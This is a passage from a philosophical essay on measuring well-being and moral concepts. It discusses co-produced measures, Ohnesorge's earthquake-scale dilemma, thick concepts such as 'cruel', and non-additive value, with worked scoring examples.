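The project had also not produced a tested measure. One promising idea was to ask clients how far they agree that they have the time, space and resources to plan ahead. Turn2us says in *Our Model of Thriving* that it may revise the theory with other organisations so that it suits their clients too. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that co-production may not suit national statistics, for which governments usually consult the public more widely. Like the public survey behind the Depravity Standard, a national consultation can collect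 many more opinions than co-production, but it gives people less chance to challenge the experts.

### The case against aligning measures with people's values

In *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, Ohnesorge (2025) argues that this approach may prevent successful measurement. He agrees that measurement gives scientists power and that this power needs to be legitimate, but doubts that researchers can satisfy stakeholders, the people a measure may help or harm, and still produce a true quantity.

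He calls something a true quantity if scientists are justified in measuring it on an interval scale, where equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. For example, the difference between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius is the same as that between 20 and 25. He thinks advocates of alignment assume, without evidence, that different groups could choose different definitions and each arrive at such a scale. Projects like the one at Turn2us can't supply that evidence, because nobody has shown that well-being is a quantity.

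#### What happened with earthquakes

Ohnesorge's main example is earthquake size. The early and widely used Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels of intensity, with criteria ranging from instrument readings to "general panic" and "great disaster". Scientists often designed such scales together with people in earthquake-prone areas, who also reported what they had felt and seen. The results were very useful for mapping dangerous places and deciding where to build.

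But intensity was not a quantity, since there was no reason to think the step from level 3 to level 5 was as big as the step from 7 to 9. The criteria could also conflict, as when the panic in a town matched one level and the damage to its buildings matched another.

In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single magnitude:

*M* = log₁₀(*A* / *A*₀).

Here *A* is the largest swing on a seismograph, and *A*₀ is the swing that a standard small earthquake would cause at the same distance. If the swing is 1,000 times the standard, the magnitude is 3. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale is based on the physical source of the earthquake. An earthquake's moment is the area of the fault that slipped, multiplied by how far it slipped and by the rigidity of the rock. Different instruments give consistent results, and seismologists have used the scale to make discoveries about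 the Earth's interior.

To do this, seismologists had to change what "earthquake size" referred to, from shaking and destruction in a particular place to an event underground. The new numbers were little use for deciding which neighbourhoods were at risk, and seismologists in this century have revived intensity reports for that purpose.

#### The dilemma

Ohnesorge uses the example to set out a dilemma:

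1. Scientists should align the value judgments in quantitative measures with stakeholders' values.
2. To turn a concept into a quantity, scientists have to change its definition and scope.
3. The new quantity often can't serve the values that the old concept served.
4. So scientists often should not turn concepts into quantities.

He doesn't want readers to accept the conclusion. He argues that anyone who rejects it but accepts the second and third steps has to give up the first. He would look for another kind of legitimacy, one that lets researchers depart from stakeholders' values while developing a scale but ensures that the scale serves stakeholders' interests in the medium or long term. He doesn't work out what this would require, and he doesn't think seismology is a model to copy.

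One successful case is limited evidence for the word "often" in the third step. Scientists had studied earthquake intensity for about a century without turning it into a quantity, which suggests that this particular concept had to change. But earthquakes have a physical source that scientists could discover. If well-being is a cluster concept with nothing comparable behind it, researchers who ignored their clients' values would lose a measure that is useful in the way an intensity scale is, without gaining a true quantity like seismic moment. Ohnesorge can fairly reply that his opponents' own method hasn't produced any true quantities.

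### What each side would have a researcher do

The two sides disagree less than Ohnesorge's title suggests. Alexandrova and Fabian accept that co-production may lead to a compromised measure that is good enough for its purpose, or to no measure at all. They also say most well-being scales are only ordinal, meaning that they rank people without showing how far apart they are. They could therefore accept the conclusion of Ohnesorge's dilemma in many cases.

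Alexandrova and Fabian disagree with Ohnesorge about what should happen when including something people value makes a scale statistically weaker. In medicine, patients often help to write questionnaires about their quality of life. If the answers to one question don't fit with the rest, statisticians may later drop it, even though the patients considered it crucial. Alexandrova and Fabian think the patients should have a say in that decision, even if the scale ends up somewhat weaker statistically. In Ohnesorge's view, researchers who want to measure a true quantity must be free to drop the question, and perhaps to redefine what they are measuring.

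A charity often doesn't need a true quantity, but it should avoid arithmetic that assumes one. Suppose Turn2us asks clients to rate their ability to plan ahead from 1 to 5. Two clients who received grants both answer 3, while two who received only advice answer 1 and 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so grants look better. But if the step from 3 to 4 is three times as large as each step below it, the answer 4 should count as 6. Advice would then have the higher average, 3.5, from the same answers. The charity could instead report how many clients in each group answered 3 or more, which doesn't depend on the size of the steps.

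Alexandrova and Fabian give the better advice for research that will be used to decide who gets help. The people affected can point out a missing good, as the Turn2us group did with justice, and a rough measure of the right thing is more useful to them than a precise measure of something else. A psychologist who wants to find out whether some part of well-being is a true quantity has more reason to follow Ohnesorge and revise the concept to fit the evidence. She should then rename the revised concept so that nobody mistakes it for what Turn2us's clients meant by thriving.

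## What is lost when a moral concept is taken apart

Turn2us's working group could fix one loss by adding justice to its account of thriving. Two arguments in moral philosophy concern losses that would remain even if the list of parts were longer and people kept the word "evil" for the worst acts. The first argument is that nobody can fully separate what a word like "cruel" describes from the condemnation it carries, so a neutral checklist for cruelty will give wrong results in new cases. The second is that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so a total score can be wrong even when the score for every part is right.

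### Could an outsider learn the word "cruel"?

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell criticised the view that values are not part of the world and that people project them onto it. On this view, which he attributed to R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie, someone who calls an act cruel notices an ordinary, non-moral feature of it and then reacts to that feature with disapproval. McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn the word from the ordinary features alone. Applied to "cruel", the argument as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out runs roughly like this:

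1. If "cruel" were a neutral description with condemnation added, an outsider could learn the description alone and then pick out exactly the acts that insiders call cruel.
2. Nobody can do this in new cases without understanding why insiders condemn those acts.
3. So "cruel" is not a neutral description with condemnation added.

The second step depends on examples. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes Margaret Little, who lists kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party as ways of being cruel. An outsider might guess that cruel acts are those that cause pain or distress, but he would then wrongly count a doctor's spinal tap as cruel.

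Simon Kirchin gives the example of a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it may be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing it may be kinder after all. Each new detail can reverse the verdict, and the list of possible details has no obvious end.

In a passage that Elstein and Hurka (2009) quote in *From thick to thin*, McDowell accepts that someone can predict how a community will use a word without sharing the community's admiration. But he thinks they will fail if they don't try to make sense of that admiration. A historian who despises duelling can still learn what counted as an insult in 1800, but she has to work out why those insults mattered to people.

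Bernard Williams used the same argument, and he also thought that people can lose thick concepts by reflecting on them. He imagined a traditional, unreflective society whose members have thick concepts but no general idea of good or bad. If they began to ask whether their way of life was right, they might abandon the old concepts and lose the knowledge they had expressed with them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they might instead keep the concepts and drop only the approval that used to go with them.

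### Concepts without a descriptive shape

Most philosophers agree that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-moral way, such as who got hurt or what the agent wanted. McDowell pointed out that cruel acts still need not share any non-moral feature, because each could differ from harmless acts in its own way. Philosophers call a moral concept "shapeless" if the things it covers share no non-moral feature that sets them apart from everything else.

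Roberts (2011) gives the example of tact in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. A tactful person may leave a conversation quietly or stay in it and draw attention to herself. She may even interrupt someone rudely to save him from an embarrassing mistake. If tact is shapeless, these acts have nothing in common that a neutral word could name, so inventing a new word wouldn't help.

Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but there is little evidence for it. Roberts says there is no conclusive argument for or against it. Cruel acts might share some feature that nobody has discovered yet, much as water turned out to be H2O.

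Väyrynen adds that the same difficulty arises with nonmoral words. It is hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. In biology, a structure can keep its role in an animal's development even when some of its underlying genes or cells have changed, so biologists may be unable to define the structure by those parts. People's failure to define "cruel" without using the word may therefore have a cause that isn't specific to morality.

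That weakens the argument as a claim about morality, but it doesn't help anyone writing a checklist. Raters will still meet cases that the written criteria don't settle, whether or not the reason is specific to moral words.

### Leaving a gap in the description

Elstein and Hurka accept that an outsider would fail, but deny that this makes "cruel" impossible to analyse. They think McDowell and Williams considered only the simplest kind of analysis, a complete description followed by a verdict. That may suit an insult that applies to all Germans and condemns them for being German. Elstein and Hurka propose two other patterns for the words that matter in ethics, which the simple one doesn't suit.

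Some moral concepts describe only the general type of feature that makes something good or bad, and people need moral judgement to identify the specific feature. A selfish act, for example, is wrong because of some feature that has to do with putting one's own happiness before other people's, but the meaning of "selfish" doesn't settle which feature. Suppose a man takes 10 units of happiness for himself when he could have given 11 to someone else. A strict impartialist will call this selfish. Someone who thinks people may give themselves some priority will not, though she may still call it selfish to take 10 units when he could have given someone else 1,000.

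Jonathan Dancy objected that any description, however vague, could be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka agree, but say that the neutral word would not cover the same things as the moral one. For example, "is a distribution of goods" is a clear description, but it covers every distribution, not just the fair ones.

In the other pattern, the description itself contains a second value judgement. Courage means accepting a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the possible harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because they were defending something of great value, whereas a man who dies rather than hand a robber a nickel is foolhardy. Someone who stays faithful to his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises doesn't show integrity, because the goal isn't important enough. To apply either word, a person has to know which goals are worth pursuing.

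This pattern also answers an objection from Hilary Putnam, who argued that cruelty cannot be defined as causing great suffering. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia without being cruel, and a person who corrupts a gifted youth to stop her from fulfilling her talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka suggest that cruelty involves causing some evil, either because one wants it or without caring about it. The table applies both definitions to Putnam's cases and two of Little's.

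| Case | Causes great pain | Causes some evil, wanting it or not caring |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates before anaesthesia | Cruel | Not cruel |
| A man corrupts a gifted girl to stop her from using her talent | Not cruel | Cruel |
| A man kicks a dog for fun | Cruel | Cruel |
| A host forgets to invite a friend | Not cruel | Depends on how bad the slight is and whether the host cared |

The second definition gives better answers, but only to someone who already knows what counts as an evil. Elstein and Hurka leave "good" and "evil" undefined, so Moore's open question argument doesn't apply to their account.

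An opponent could say that "good" means something different in each analysis, so a person must already know what integrity is to tell whether a goal is good in the sense that matters for integrity. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because if defending Greece was worth dying for, it was surely also worth refusing a bribe for.

Roberts agrees that McDowell's outsider doesn't refute analyses like these. Under them, it is very unlikely, but not impossible, that an outsider could learn to use "tactful" without making any value judgements. Philosophers who think that thick concepts cannot be analysed at all have to say that this is impossible. They also have to say that calling an act tactful evaluates it directly and is not a way of calling it good. The outsider argument doesn't support that second claim. It seems to refute only definitions that leave no room for moral judgement, which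 are the ones a tester would most like to have.

### Is the condemnation part of the meaning?

Väyrynen questions the view, usually shared by both sides, that evaluation is part of the meaning of "cruel" and "selfish". He thinks the evaluation is normally a background assumption. For example, most people who use the word "chaste" approve of chastity, and because everyone knows this, listeners assume approval unless something suggests otherwise.

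His evidence comes partly from what people avoid saying. Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind "chaste" will be as reluctant to ask whether Isolde is chaste, or to say that she isn't, as to say that she is. If praise were part of what "Isolde is chaste" states, the question and the denial should not convey it. Background assumptions do survive in questions and denials, as when "Has he stopped smoking?" and "He hasn't stopped smoking" both suggest that he used to smoke.

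People can also use an evaluative word without making the evaluation. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. The speaker seems to use "lewd" in its ordinary sense without condemning anything.

The evidence on the other side is that people can't simply cancel the evaluation in a thick word such as "selfish." It sounds wrong to call someone selfish for taking the last piece of cake and then add that one isn't suggesting there was anything bad about it. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter tested such sentences in experiments. According to *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, they reasoned that if the evaluation were only a conversational hint, people could cancel it without contradicting themselves. Someone who says "There is the door," for example, can add that she isn't asking anyone to leave.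 The results agreed with the usual view that cancelling the evaluation sounds bad.

These experiments are evidence against treating the evaluation as only a hint, but weaker evidence against Väyrynen's view, since he also expects a flat denial to sound odd. Researchers would need to test indirect cases like the carnival as well. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends the opposing view that many thick concepts, and perhaps all, logically imply an evaluation.

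Väyrynen also doubts that people must agree that justice is good before they can argue about what it is. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen considers Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who thinks justice is whatever serves the ruler. Thrasymachus despises justice, yet he is clearly arguing about the same thing as the people who praise it. This is hard to explain if "just" partly means "good".

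If Väyrynen is right, an atheist could reliably identify blasphemous remarks without disapproving of them. But he would still need to understand what believers find offensive. What a thick word describes may also vary with context. People may call someone generous with money, time or sympathy, and a rater has to know which kind matters. So even if the evaluation isn't part of a word's meaning, the description may still be hard to write down.

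### What a rater's manual can contain

A manual for rating cruelty can use plain criteria, such as whether the victim was in pain for more than an hour. Raters will usually agree, but some of their answers will be wrong, as when the criteria count Putnam's surgeon as cruel for operating without anesthetic. Alternatively, the manual can use words such as "needless" or "exceptional", which identify cruelty more accurately but leave each rater to decide how much pain is needless.

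Training can make raters fill such gaps in the same way. After discussing twenty practice cases with a supervisor, they may agree closely about which pain was needless, though nobody has written the rule down. Their agreement is evidence that they have learned a shared way of judging, but not that the manual describes it. A second team given only the manual might judge quite differently.

Raters applying a moral word from their own community have an advantage because they already understand why people condemn the acts it describes. McDowell's argument suggests that disagreement will appear mainly in unfamiliar cases and among raters from outside that community.

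To test a manual for classifying acts as cruel, a researcher could give new cases to two groups from the same community. One group would use the manual, and the other would judge without it whether each act was cruel. If the manual's users agreed with one another but not with the other group, the manual would have replaced the ordinary concept of cruelty with a neater one. A court might accept that for the sake of predictable decisions, but a psychologist who published the results as findings about cruelty would be misleading her readers.

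Elstein and Hurka's analyses could also help people who write manuals, because they show which parts of a concept require a value judgement. For courage, a form could have separate questions about what the person risked, what she hoped to achieve, and whether the goal was worth the risk. Raters could answer the first two from the record. If they disagreed only on the third, the researcher would know that the disagreement was moral and not the result of careless reading.

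### Wholes that are not sums

Even if raters score every part correctly, the total can be wrong. *The Significance of Value Additivity* defines value as additive if the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. In some familiar cases outside morality, value is not additive. Mediocre footballers who coordinate well can beat a team of brilliant individuals who don't, and a cook can combine tasty ingredients into a disgusting dish.

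Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts, and he thought that such wholes were common in ethics. In his main example, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and consciousness by itself also has little value, but a person's awareness of the beautiful object is worth far more than the sum of the two. Moore also thought that adding something bad could improve a whole. When a wicked person is justly punished, the pain is a second evil, but the situation may be better than if he had gone unpunished.

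Adding up separate scores for the parts of an act can miss the effect of their combination, as with pleasure in cruelty. If enjoyment is worth 2 points and a cruel act −6, a torturer who enjoys his work scores −4, better than the −6 of one who takes no pleasure in it. Most people would say that the enjoyment makes the torturer worse. If the right score is −9, the combination of cruelty and enjoyment must contribute another −5.

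#### Kagan and the additive fallacy

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked a common way of arguing in moral philosophy that depends on adding up the contributions of separate factors. Someone describes two cases that differ in only one factor and infers how much that factor matters in general. Kagan called these "contrast arguments", according to *The Significance of Value Additivity*.

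In 1975, James Rachels imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but as he walks in, the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

Kagan objects that this conclusion follows only if the difference between killing and letting die adds the same amount in every case. The difference might not matter when comparing two men who both want a child dead for money, yet still matter a great deal in other cases. Suppose a stranger will die unless a woman spends her life savings on his treatment. Many people think she may refuse, but nobody thinks she may kill a stranger to keep her savings.

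Psychologists make the same assumption when they measure how much one feature matters and use that figure in every total. The Depravity Standard, for example, adds up ratings that the public gave to each feature separately. A rating of 57 for showing off may be accurate for an otherwise ordinary murder, but it is little help in estimating how much showing off would add to a murder in which the victim had already suffered for hours.

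#### Holism about reasons

Moore thought that a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, though the whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Dancy thinks that the part's own value can change. According to his holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason for doing something in one situation may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. A woman who borrows a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to him, but that reason may disappear if she learns that he stole it from a library.

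Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a case about inequality from Derek Parfit. In outcome A, everyone is equally well off. Outcome A+ contains the same people, just as well off as in A, plus others whose lives are worth living but not as good. Parfit called the inequality in A+ a bad feature but said it doesn't make A+ worse than A. If Parfit is right, an index of social welfare that always subtracted points for inequality would get this case wrong.

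A critic can fairly answer that, in this case, Dancy has described the reasons too loosely. Perhaps the woman's reason was that she borrowed the book from its owner, not just that she borrowed it, and that reason may hold in every case. But each exception that the researcher writes into a checklist item makes the item longer and harder to score, and there may always be another exception.

Roberts argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be analysed must also accept a form of holism, since what makes one act tactful may make another tactless. Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness has such far-reaching consequences. The examples of the book and the torturer support holism about the parts of goodness whichever of them is right.

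In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the unpopular view that the total value of something is always the sum of how good or bad each of its features is. Someone who holds this view can account for the torturer by counting "enjoys another person's suffering" as a single bad feature and giving no separate points for enjoyment. This gives the right total, but only because the list of features now includes a combination of enjoyment and what is enjoyed.

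### Putting the interactions into the formula

Statisticians have a standard way to let parts affect one another. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *w*ᵢ be its weight. The value of a case is then

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ,

where the second sum covers every pair of features. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ counts only if both features of the pair are present. For the torturer, the two ordinary weights are 2 for enjoyment and −6 for cruelty, and the weight for the pair is −5, so *V* = 2 − 6 − 5 = −9. Without cruelty, enjoyment still adds 2.

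A researcher can use the formula without deciding between Moore and Dancy. Moore would say that enjoyment is still worth 2 in an act of torture, and that the combination adds −5. Dancy would say that enjoyment is worth 2 in a harmless game but 2 − 5 = −3 in an act of torture. Both get a total of −9.

Some interactions disappear if the researcher changes the scale. If the seriousness of a wrong is the harm multiplied by the wrongdoer's share of responsibility, then adding the logarithms of the two puts the cases in the right order. No change of scale that keeps the cases in order can remove the interaction in the torturer's case, because enjoyment makes the game better and the torture worse, and in a simple sum it would have to push every case in the same direction.

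The interaction model therefore answers the claim that moral parts can't be combined at all. The trouble is the number of weights. With 25 yes-or-no items, as in the Depravity Standard, there are

25 × 24 / 2 = 300

pairs, each with its own weight, in addition to the original 25. Features may also interact in threes, which adds 2,300 more weights. If every combination can have a value of its own, there are 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 of them, or about 33.6 million.

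No collection of case files could cover every possible combination of features. The 582 murders behind the Depravity Standard's percentiles can contain at most 582 different combinations, fewer than 2 in every 100,000 of those possible. Even a pair of features can be rare. If two unrelated features each occur in 5 percent of murders, they will occur together in 0.25 percent, or one or two of the 582 files. The files also record only what happened, so somebody would still have to judge how bad each murder was.

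A survey could do better by testing pairs of features. Researchers could describe one murder with none of the 25 features, 25 murders with one feature each, and 300 with two, which makes 326 descriptions. If 1,273 people, the number who set the Depravity Standard's weights, each rated 20 descriptions, every description would get about 78 ratings. Such a study is realistic, but it would leave the researchers guessing about murders with three or more features, which are likely to include many of the worst.

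A simpler option is to include only a few interactions that seem morally important, such as the one between pleasure and the victim's suffering, and a sensible researcher would probably do this. But leaving a pair out of the formula sets the weight of its interaction to zero, so she would need a reason to believe that the two features don't interact.

### Losses that better data won't repair

Collecting more ratings reduces imprecision, but not the losses described in this section. If raters disagree by a point or two about how kind someone is, a researcher can average more ratings. If a manual defines cruelty as causing great pain, raters who follow it will wrongly label a surgeon who causes great pain as cruel, even if they all agree.

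The torturer example shows the same thing for totals. Suppose the researcher knows the correct value of all four combinations of enjoyment and cruelty. She then fits a simple sum to these values, choosing a starting value and one weight for each feature to minimize the squared errors.

| Case | Correct value | Best simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| No enjoyment, no cruelty | 0 | 1.25 |
| Enjoyment of a harmless game | 2 | 0.75 |
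| Cruelty without enjoyment | −6 | −7.25 |
| Cruelty with enjoyment | −9 | −7.75 |

The best weighted sum is wrong by 1.25 points in every case. It also gives enjoyment a weight of −0.5, which implies that people would be slightly better off not enjoying harmless games. Collecting more ratings would make the estimated weights more precise, but the formula would still be wrong. This problem differs from incommensurability because the features can be weighed against each other, but their relative weights change from case to case.

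How much damage each loss does depends on how the researcher represents the concept:

| Problem | Single feature | Profile | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are imprecise | Affected, but more raters help | Each score affected, but more raters help | Affected, but some errors cancel out |
| A description misses part of a moral word | Affected if the feature is cruelty, but not if it is the number of deaths | Affected in each score for a thick concept | Affected, and the total hides which part is at fault |
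| Parts change one another's value | No total to distort, but the feature may be good in one case and bad in another | The scores survive, but some comparisons fail | Affected unless the formula includes the right interactions |

A researcher can avoid the problem with thick words by counting something plain, such as deaths. Outsiders can then apply her description, but the moral judgement now lies in her decision to count deaths rather than something else.

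Profiles can also mislead. In the earlier example, one person ranked above another if she scored higher on both honesty and kindness. That rule assumes that more of each virtue always makes a person better. Kant remarked that coolness makes a scoundrel not only more dangerous but also more abominable. If two hired killers are equally cruel and one is also braver and more patient, he scores higher on two virtues and lower on none, yet he may well be the worse man. The separate scores are still accurate, and a reader who sees them side by side can notice the combination, but a ranking rule would have to include how the traits interact.

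The researcher can also ask people to judge whole cases. They can then take every interaction into account without a formula, including interactions nobody has thought to list. But, as with overall ratings of moral character, she won't know what standards they used.
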